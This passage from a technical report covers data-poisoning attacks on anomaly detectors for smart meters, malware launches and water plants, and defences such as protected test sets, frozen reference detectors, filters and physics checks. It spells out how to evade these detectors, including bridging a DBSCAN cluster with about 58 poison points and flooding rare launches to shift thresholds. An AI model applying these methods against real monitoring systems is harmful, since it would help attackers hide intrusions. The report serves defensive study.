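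The researchers trained the detector on real readings from 2014 and 2015, after making some of the meters report too little electricity from April to June 2014. As expected, this lowered the lower threshold, but it also raised the upper one. The false readings pulled down the usual value for those months, which is an average over both years, so the honest readings from 2015 looked unusually high. This one simple kind of false reading therefore widened the range in which later attacks could report too much or too little electricity without being detected. The attack needed access to many meters; the researchers tested it with 20% to 70% of them compromised.

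They measured the damage by the revenue lost before an alarm. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 meters that each under-report by 100 watts cost the utility $17.28 a day, or about $1,555 over an undetected 90-day attack. They also measured the average time between false alarms, which an operator could monitor without knowing about any attack.

| Method of fitting the thresholds | Days between false alarms, clean training data | Days between false alarms, poisoned meters |
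|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, weighted | 364 | 334 |
| Cauchy loss, weighted | 45.5 | 115 |
| Cauchy loss, unweighted | 45.5 | 104 |

The first row is closest to the original detector. False alarms in that row were already so rare that the measure could barely improve, since the researchers enter 364 days when a year has only one false alarm. In the other two rows, poisoning made false alarms less than half as frequent, which would look like an improvement.

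The Cauchy loss is the researchers' defence. Ordinary least squares gives a training value more influence the further it lies from the fitted threshold. With the Cauchy loss, the influence of a value at distance s is proportional to

s / (β² + s²),

where β is a constant. This rises until s = β and then falls, so a value ten times as far away as β has only about a fifth of the maximum influence. In the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, it led to losses from undetected attacks that were as low as or lower than those with the other methods. The cost is visible in the table, because on clean data it caused a false alarm about every six weeks instead of at most about once a year. The study doesn't report AUROC or F1, so it shows poison widening a learned threshold but leaves open how those scores would have changed.

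### F-Secure's distributed detector

The security company F-Secure tested a similar attack on a detector that learns from thousands of customers' computers. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes the attacks, and *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports the company's work on defences.

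The detector looks at which programs start which others. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command prompt, but Word starting the command prompt is rare and suggests that someone has opened a malicious document. The detector scores each pair by comparing how often the two programs occur together with how often each occurs separately. Lower scores are more suspicious, unlike the anomaly scores in the rest of this report.

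Percentiles of the scores divide the pairs into categories. The 90% of launches with the highest scores are in category 1, those between the 1st and 10th percentiles are in category 2, and so on. If each boundary is a tenth of the one before, category 4 starts at about the rarest 1 in 1,000 launches and category 6 at about the rarest 1 in 100,000.

An attacker who wants to use a pair in category 6 can make it look common by reporting it many times. The attacker can instead report thousands of other rare launches. These fill the low end of the distribution and lower all the thresholds, so the target pair ends up in a less suspicious category. In F-Secure's tests, one computer among 3,149 could move the target from category 6 to category 4 in most cases. One such attack added 60,862 launches. Searching the training data for the target pair would not reveal the attack, because the poison doesn't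 contain it.

Combining the computers' reports by median or trimmed mean, which normally limits one participant's influence, gave little protection. Most of the added pairs appeared only in the attacker's report, so there was nothing to compare them with. These methods also changed the model a great deal even without an attack. Patel warns that they could move some rare, highly suspicious pairs from category 6 to category 1, which is what the attacker wants.

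F-Secure had more success with a second detector that looks for unusual reports before combining them. In a test of this attack, it flagged all 1,000 poisoned reports, and over 99.5% of the reports it flagged were poisoned. That precision is partly due to the number of poisoned reports in the test. In a three-month trial with no known poisoning, the detector flagged about 40 of more than 40,000 reports a day, mostly because of isolated events or unusual but legitimate activity. If a single attacker were among those flagged, nearly all the flagged reports would be false alarms, although discarding so few would do little harm to the model.

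### Attacks labelled as normal in the evaluation set

In the cases discussed so far, the evaluation labels were mostly correct. An operator who takes training and evaluation data from the same stream may include some of the attacker's records in both, labeled "normal". Accepting those records then counts as correct, even for a detector that learned to accept them from the poisoned training data, and flagging them counts as a false alarm.

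Suppose a clean detector and a poisoned one are both tested on 10,000 normal inputs and 200 attacks, 40 of which are examples of the target anomaly. Each detector catches 144 of the other 160 attacks and raises 100 false alarms. The clean detector also catches all 40 targets, while the poisoned one misses them all.

| | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with correct labels | 0.76 | 0.65 |
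| F1 with the targets labelled normal | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| False-alarm rate with correct labels | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate with the targets labelled normal | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The wrong labels reverse the ranking, so an operator who kept the detector with the higher F1 would choose the poisoned one. A larger evaluation set from the same stream wouldn't help, since it would contain the same proportion of wrong labels.

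AUROC is less sensitive to this error. The 40 mislabelled attacks are only 0.4% of the inputs labelled normal, so they can lower the clean detector's AUROC by at most about 0.004 compared with its value on the other inputs. But because the targets are now labelled normal, AUROC doesn't fall when their scores drop.

Wrong labels in the validation data can also raise the threshold of a detector trained on clean data. Suppose that at a higher threshold, the clean detector would catch 134 of the other attacks and none of the targets, with 60 false alarms. With correct labels, raising the threshold would lower F1 from 0.76 to 0.68, so the operator would keep the lower threshold. With the targets labelled normal, raising it would increase F1 from 0.65 to 0.76, so the operator would choose the higher threshold and miss the targets.

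These results follow from how the scores are calculated. They show that contaminated evaluation data can hide the damage, but not how often attackers get the same records into both sets.

### What clean test data revealed

Ordinary scores often show the damage clearly when researchers contaminate only the training data and keep correct labels for everything else. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) added attacks to the supposedly normal training data of six neural detectors. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset of network flows that Spelter and colleagues later used, an autoencoder's F1 fell from 63% with clean training data to 42% when attacks made up 12% of that data. With clean training data, its F1 had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points over 20 runs.

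When the only contamination was attacks by botnets (networks of hijacked computers), at 1% of the training data, the autoencoder detected none of the botnet attacks in the test. F1 fell to 53%, so an operator with a clean baseline would have noticed a problem. But the operator would have needed separate results for each kind of attack to find the source, because 1% contamination with denial-of-service attacks also lowered F1, to 50%.

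*Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, extended the comparison to newer datasets and added a modified autoencoder that keeps its internal representations of normal data close together. On one dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the detector that scored best on clean data had an F1 of 85%, which fell by more than 30 points at 12% contamination. The two papers don't show that the modified autoencoder improves on the ordinary one on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, because its results there are identical to those the 2022 paper gave for the ordinary autoencoder at all four contamination levels. The results may match because the earlier version already had a penalty on its internal representations.

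After each round of training, both papers reset the threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on a labelled fifth of the test set. They therefore measured the damage contamination did to the anomaly scores, but not any damage it might do to a threshold learned from the training data.

The August 2026 benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues used the same approach on the SWaT water-plant data. For every contaminated detector, they chose a new threshold on the same clean validation set and then tested it on clean data. They tested three kinds of contamination, each at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training pool:

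- Random injection added randomly chosen attack readings.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise slightly altered existing normal readings.

| Detector | What its anomaly score measures | F1 on clean data | Largest loss of F1 in any condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | Reconstruction error over 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
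| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density compared with nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Spread of angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
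| PCA | Error after keeping the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector (CBLOF) | Distance from clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre fitted to the most typical data | 0.726 | 0.126 |

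Random injection at the 1% level lowered F1 for several detectors, to 0.398 for LOF, 0.440 for LSTM-AE, 0.335 for KNN and 0.305 for ABOD. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD had an F1 of about 0.20 to 0.22, roughly what a monitor would get by raising an alarm at every reading. All of this damage was visible in the F1 scores. Even PCA's largest loss was more than ten times the standard deviation of its F1 on clean data, though that standard deviation comes from only three runs.

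Detectors that compare an input with its nearest neighbours are especially sensitive to random injection. KNN, for example, used a sample of 50,000 training points. At the 1% level, about 495 of these would be attack readings, an average of about 14 for each of the 36 attacks. Five similar readings are enough to give a test reading from the same attack a low score. The random split may have exaggerated this effect, because readings taken seconds apart could be divided between the training and test sets. An operator facing a new attack wouldn't have such close matches in the training data.

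Ozbek and colleagues warn that using clean validation and test sets may be optimistic, because the errors that contaminate training data could also affect those sets. If attack readings were also labelled normal in the validation and test data, F1 might not reveal the loss in performance as clearly. Feature noise had little effect because its standard deviation was only 15% of each sensor's own, so the result doesn't show that the detectors could withstand larger or coordinated changes.

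### Why PCA can survive one kind of poison and fail against another

PCA's performance fell only slightly in the benchmark, which seems to conflict with Nelson's experiments, where well-timed extra traffic greatly raised PCA's miss rate. The results probably differ because the poison in Nelson's experiments pushed in one direction and the benchmark's did not.

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. If a share p of the training data lies a distance a from the rest in one direction, it adds a variance of p(1 − p)a² in that direction. With p = 0.09 and a = 1, this is about 0.08. If the same points are spread evenly over 30 perpendicular directions, each direction gets only about 0.003. If the least variable direction the detector keeps has a variance of 0.02, the detector would start treating the concentrated poison's direction as normal, but none of the scattered poison's directions.

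Random injection on SWaT draws readings from many attacks on different parts of the plant, so its effect is probably closer to the scattered case. Similarity-targeted injection chooses attack readings close to the average, which makes *a* small and adds little variance in any direction, so it isn't directed in this sense either. Ozbek and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

F1 can also stay stable when a detector stops catching one particular attack, and the benchmark wouldn't show this because it doesn't report recall for each attack. PCA also had fewer detections to lose, since it already missed 31% of attack readings when trained on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues suggest that PCA and the one-class SVM offer a good balance of accuracy, robustness and efficiency in their setup. That advice is useful to an operator worried about careless labelling, but it gives little assurance against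 an attacker who knows that the detector uses PCA.

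## Checks that can expose the damage

An operator could find out whether PCA had stopped catching one of the SWaT attacks by testing it on each attack separately.

### A protected set of known anomalies

The operator collects recorded or simulated anomalies, labels them by kind and stores them where nobody who contributes to the training stream can change them. This keeps the attacker's records out of the evaluation data. After each retraining, the operator runs the new detector on this set at the threshold it will use in service and reports the miss rate for each kind, so good results on other kinds can't hide misses on the kind the attacker targeted.

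Separate results can reveal damage that F1 misses. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (September 2026), Nijsse, Su and colleagues tested an autoencoder that ten simulated water plants trained together. Each plant trained on one of ten periods of normal SWaT data and sent only the changes in the model's weights to a server, which averaged them. Three of the plants then mixed recordings of chosen attacks into their normal data. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

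| Score | Seven honest plants only | With the three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.771 | 0.773 |
| AUPRC | 0.797 | 0.780 |
| Recall on the chosen attacks | 0.198 | 0.133 |
| Recall on the other attacks | 0.715 | 0.711 |

The damage showed in AUPRC but not in F1. AUPRC fell by more than three times the standard deviation between runs, although Nijsse and colleagues describe it as barely moving.

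The damage was also modest. The clean detector already missed about 80% of the readings in the chosen attacks, and the poison lowered recall on those readings by less than one percentage point in nine of the 20 runs. In the other eleven, it lowered recall by an average of 11.7 points. The attackers trained on the same recordings that the researchers used for testing, so a fresh version of the same attack might be harder to hide.

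A protected set can give an earlier warning of gradual poisoning if the operator also records how far each anomaly's score is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a known attack scores 0.36, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.21 after four successive retrainings. Recall is 100% each time, but the shrinking margin suggests that the next detector may miss the attack.

The main difficulty is obtaining the anomalies. Staging attacks on a working plant is expensive and can be dangerous, and old recordings become less useful as sensors and equipment change. An informed attacker can also choose an anomaly that isn't in the set or use a trigger. The operator should therefore keep the set's contents secret and add new variants, although no set can cover every attack.

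### Comparing a new detector with an old one

An operator can also keep an older detector without retraining it and run it on the same inputs as the current one. The inputs on which the two disagree can reveal a change even when their evaluation scores are equal.

Suppose the frozen version of the invented water-plant monitor catches 160 of 200 attack readings and raises 98 false alarms. After retraining, the monitor again catches 160 and raises 98 false alarms, so F1 is 0.70 for both. They don't catch the same readings, however:

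| | New detector: alarm | New detector: no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector: alarm | 150 | 10 |
| Frozen detector: no alarm | 10 | 30 |

The new detector no longer flags ten readings that the old one flagged, and it flags ten others instead. If all ten missed readings come from the false low level in one tank, the operator has a specific change to investigate. Even two cleanly trained detectors disagree on some readings, so the operator needs to know how much they usually differ.

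Unlike a protected set, this comparison doesn't require labelled anomalies. The operator can run both detectors on live data and inspect the inputs that only the frozen one flags. This could catch a target that is absent from the evaluation set, or an anomaly carrying an unknown trigger, when the attacker uses it. The check works only if the frozen detector flags that input, and even clean detectors accept some triggered anomalies.

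The frozen detector must also predate the poisoning. If the attack began before the operator saved the frozen copy, both detectors would be poisoned and might classify the target as normal. A copy from the previous week would therefore reveal little of a gradual attack. An attacker could also cause many harmless differences between the two detectors' results so that staff stop investigating them.

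An older copy protects better against slow poisoning but becomes less accurate as normal behaviour changes. SWaT's chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal recording and the later attack recording, as reagents ran out and probes became dirty. Nijsse and colleagues' clean detector had an F1 of 0.27 and a precision of 0.16 when the data included these sensors and a scaling fault worsened the problem. F1 rose to 0.756 after they removed the sensors and corrected the fault.

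A detector in that state is a poor reference. If it raised false alarms on 10% of the 9,800 normal readings in the example and the current detector on 1%, the operator would have to find the ten lost attack readings among at least 882 harmless disagreements. It helps to keep several frozen copies of different ages and to update the reference only with data that staff have checked. Both add work, and checked data may still contain poison that is hard to spot.

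FLTrust, an existing method for shared training, also uses a trusted reference. The server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that change the model in a similar direction. When Nijsse and colleagues tested four kinds of data poisoning, recall on the chosen attacks fell by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points with FLTrust, compared with 6.0 to 8.6 with simple averaging. These figures come from only three runs per attack. Spelter and colleagues' check for triggers also compares a suspect model with one based on trusted data.

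### Estimating how much poison an anomaly needs

Those comparisons check for damage after it has happened. An operator can also estimate in advance how many poison points an attacker would need to make the detector accept a particular anomaly. For the centroid detector, the earlier formulas give this number. Bhargava (2019) makes similar estimates for three other detectors in the doctoral dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*.

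The simplest case is DBSCAN, which groups points into clusters and treats points outside every cluster as anomalies. A point is in a dense region if at least *m* points, including itself, lie within a distance ε of it. Each cluster grows by adding every point within ε of one of its dense points, so an attacker can build a bridge of closely spaced points from the cluster to the anomaly. If the anomaly is a distance *d* from the cluster, Bhargava estimates the number of poison points as

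m × ⌈d / (2ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With m = 30, ε = 0.4 and d = 2, the estimate is 90 points.

The dissertation presents this as the minimum for an attacker who doesn't know the training data, but a bridge can be built with fewer points. In the example, the attacker could put 1, 28, 28 and 1 points at distances of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 from the cluster. Each of these points would have at least 30 points within 0.4 of it, counting itself and, where they are in range, the nearest cluster point and the anomaly. If that cluster point is in a dense region, 58 poison points are enough. Overestimating the number of points an attacker needs makes a detector look safer than it is.

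A second estimate assumes that the attacker knows the training data and can use ordinary points that already lie between the cluster and the anomaly. It subtracts the expected number of these points, assuming that distances from the cluster's centre are normally distributed.

Bhargava compared both estimates with the number of poison points that a step-by-step search needed to hide real anomalies in five datasets, covering network intrusions, web traffic, thyroid disease and credit card fraud. The first estimate was too high, as expected for a worst case, and the second was close to the number the search needed. On average, the attacker had to control about 6% of the training data, and 5% was enough to raise the chance of evasion from zero to about 80%. For the two datasets whose sample size the dissertation gives, 6% of the 700 normal points is about 42. A better search might have needed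 fewer poison points.

The false-alarm rate would not have revealed these attacks. It fell in seven of the nine tests and stayed the same in the other two, because the growing cluster absorbed some normal points that had previously caused false alarms. The cap on false alarms that limits attacks on a centroid detector would therefore have had no effect. The model predicted this rate less accurately than it estimated the amount of poison needed. For one kind of network attack, it predicted 1.5% after poisoning, but the actual rate was 0.3%.

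Bhargava also derived estimates for the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM, and checked them against real anomalies in standard datasets. A poster on the SVM work, *Poisoning Attacks Against SVM based Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Bhargava and Clifton, 2019), puts the share of training data an attacker needs to control at 0.01%. That figure can't apply to a training set as small as 700 points, where 0.01% is less than one point, so it is hard to use without the size of the training set it came from.

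Operators can use these estimates to decide which known anomalies need the closest monitoring. They could also repeat the calculation after each retraining, since a falling estimate would show that the boundary had moved closer to an anomaly. The calculation takes little computation, but it requires a specific anomaly and an accurate model of the detector. Bhargava notes that an attacker may also be able to alter the anomaly so that it starts closer to the normal data.

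The dissertation also proposes detecting the poison bridge by moving data points slightly. Because the bridge is narrow, an anomaly at its end may land back outside the cluster, while a normal point usually has dense data on all sides. Moving the data by an average of 11% exposed the hidden anomalies but also caused false alarms, whose rate rose from 0.4% to 5% on one network dataset. An attacker could resist this check by widening the bridge, but that would require more poison.

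### Filtering the training data

Filters are meant to remove poison before the detector learns from it, so they don't depend on what the evaluation set contains. A simple filter is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm, but gradual poisoning gets past it by staying below the alarm threshold. Robust PCA instead keeps extreme values but limits their influence.

A filter is more reliable if the operator fits it to data the attacker can't reach. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested this with classifiers. They measured the distance from each new training example to its fifth-nearest neighbour in a small trusted set of the same class, and removed examples whose distance exceeded the 90th percentile for trusted data. The table shows the classifiers' test error.

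| Data | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 11.2% | 11.7% | 19.5% | 11.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 3.7% | 4.4% | 39.1% | 7.9% |

Poison made up 20% of the training set. The filter removed most of its effect and only slightly increased the error on clean data. But the attacker had designed the poison to do as much damage as possible, without considering whether it looked unusual. When the attacker only changed the labels of genuine examples, the poison was much harder to find. Paudice and colleagues also point out that an attacker who gains access to the trusted set can poison the filter.

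Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested attacks designed to evade five kinds of filter, including ones that remove points far from their neighbours, points the model fits badly and points that depart from the main directions of variation in the data. The attacks coordinate the poison points, for example by placing several close together so that none looks isolated. Adding 3% poison raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (2021), the journal version, reports the same figures for the spam classifier.

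The increases in test error were large enough for ordinary evaluation to reveal the attacks, even though the filters missed them. Like the later attacks by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, these attacks show that a filter's success against careless poison is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

### How AUROC can favour the wrong filter

Researchers often judge a filter by its AUROC or AUPRC, which measure how well it ranks poisoned data above clean data. These scores don't measure how much damage remains after filtering, so a filter can score well and still leave most of the damage in place, much as a poisoned detector can score well despite the damage.

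*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) showed this with image classifiers trained on 50,000 small photographs. The attacker changed 3% of the labels but none of the images. In one experiment, this made the classifier label dogs as "cats" when the images contained a trigger. Dey and Islam tested two filters. One was Confident Learning, an existing method for finding incorrect labels. The other compared each image with the average features of its assigned class and of the other classes. Dey and Islam scored every training image with each filter, removed the 2,728 most suspicious images and retrained the classifier.

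| Filter | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC, but its AUPRC was about half as high, and attacks succeeded more than twice as often after it was applied. AUROC was higher for the worse filter in two of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam tested.

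Two filters with the same AUROC can remove very different numbers of poisoned images because the operator removes only the images at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the operator removes the top 2,728. A filter that ranks 5% of the clean images above all the poison and the rest below it has an AUROC of 0.95, but those 2,425 clean images leave room to remove only 303 poisoned ones. Another filter with the same AUROC might rank 90% of the poison first and remove at least 1,350 poisoned images.

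AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking and matched the results better here. It can't fully replace retraining, because the damage also depends on which poisoned images remain. Dey and Islam report cases in which a filter with a higher AUPRC left a slightly stronger attack, but some of those differences are small. One was 2.7 percentage points, about one standard deviation between training runs for one of the two filters.

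The experiments also support basing a filter on something the attacker couldn't influence. A check that compared each label with those of similar images had an AUROC of 0.546 when it used features from the poisoned classifier, because that classifier had learned to fit the false labels. The same check reached 0.967 with features from a public image model that wasn't trained on those labels. Running that model took about 8% as long as training the classifier once.

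An attacker who knew that the filter relied on comparison with class averages could choose label changes that the filter would rank as unsuspicious. In one test, the filter then found only 1.4% of these changes. But in a separate test where the filter could delete 5% of the data, attack success after retraining was about 24%, roughly the same as for an attacker who ignored the filter. Avoiding the filter probably forced the attacker to use less effective label changes. This attacker could only choose which labels to change, so one who could also redesign the rest of the attack might do better.

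All these results come from classifiers trained on one image dataset. A detector trained only on normal data has no other classes for this filter to compare, and a public image model may not provide useful features for industrial sensors. The warning about AUROC applies more widely, because any filter that deletes only a few records depends on which ones it ranks highest.

### Checks against physical laws

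The physics of a water plant is another reference that an attacker can't change. Water that enters a tank must either raise the level or flow out, and a running pump should produce a flow. Nijsse and colleagues used such relations to decide whether a plant's data could contribute to the shared detector.

If a tank has an area of 1.5 square metres, an inflow of 2.4 cubic metres an hour and no outflow, its level should rise by about 2.2 mm in five seconds. In one SWaT attack, the reported level fell by 1 mm a second while the tank was filling. A fall of 5 mm in five seconds would contradict the flow readings, even if every individual reading were within its usual range.

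The method finds these relations in clean data and measures how much each one normally varies because of noise. It allows errors up to 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the errors on clean data. If more than 1% of the rows in a plant's training data exceed this limit for at least one relation, the server excludes that plant's update.

The server accepted the data from all ten honest SWaT plants and rejected all 60 sets of fabricated data, in which readings no longer matched the pumps and valves. It also rejected 57 of 60 sets containing unaltered recordings of attacks.

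Nijsse and colleagues then assumed that the attackers knew the rules and made the smallest changes to their sensor readings that would satisfy them. The server accepted 38 of these 60 altered sets. However, obeying the rules weakened the poison, and this alone prevented 55% of the loss of recall on the chosen attacks. Excluding the sets that the attackers couldn't repair raised this to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). These figures combine five methods of averaging the plants' updates.

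About a fifth of the damage therefore remained on average, but this varied with how many attackers the server excluded. All the damage was prevented in runs where it excluded all three, but only 19% to 40% in runs where it excluded none. Some of the accepted data was implausible, including a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would probably have caught.

The protection depends on which quantities the plant measures. These results used nine rules, which 20 of the 35 SWaT attacks broke. Only 12 attacks broke a stricter selection of five rules, and excluding data then gave no significant benefit beyond that of making attackers obey the rules. The researchers introduced the larger set after seeing that the smaller one missed a ten-hour attack, so its coverage of new attacks may be lower. The rules covered 3 of 14 attacks on WADI, a water-distribution testbed with fewer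 useful flow measurements, and rejected nothing on a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine.

The 1% limit also leaves little room for adjustment. A limit of 0.5% would have excluded an honest plant, and one of 2% would have let in nearly all the altered data. Honest plants with different equipment might need separate rules. The tests didn't cover this because all ten simulated plants came from the same testbed.

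Plants may not want to send their raw data to a central server, so Nijsse and colleagues built a cryptographic check that lets a plant prove, without revealing the readings, that a random sample of its data obeys the rules. Each proof took about 12 seconds to produce. It doesn't prove that the plant trained on that data, so an attacker could submit honest readings for the check and train on poisoned ones. Even if the check could prove which data the plant trained on, an attacker could design poison to do as much damage as possible within the rules, instead of repairing recorded attacks. The researchers leave open how much damage that would do.
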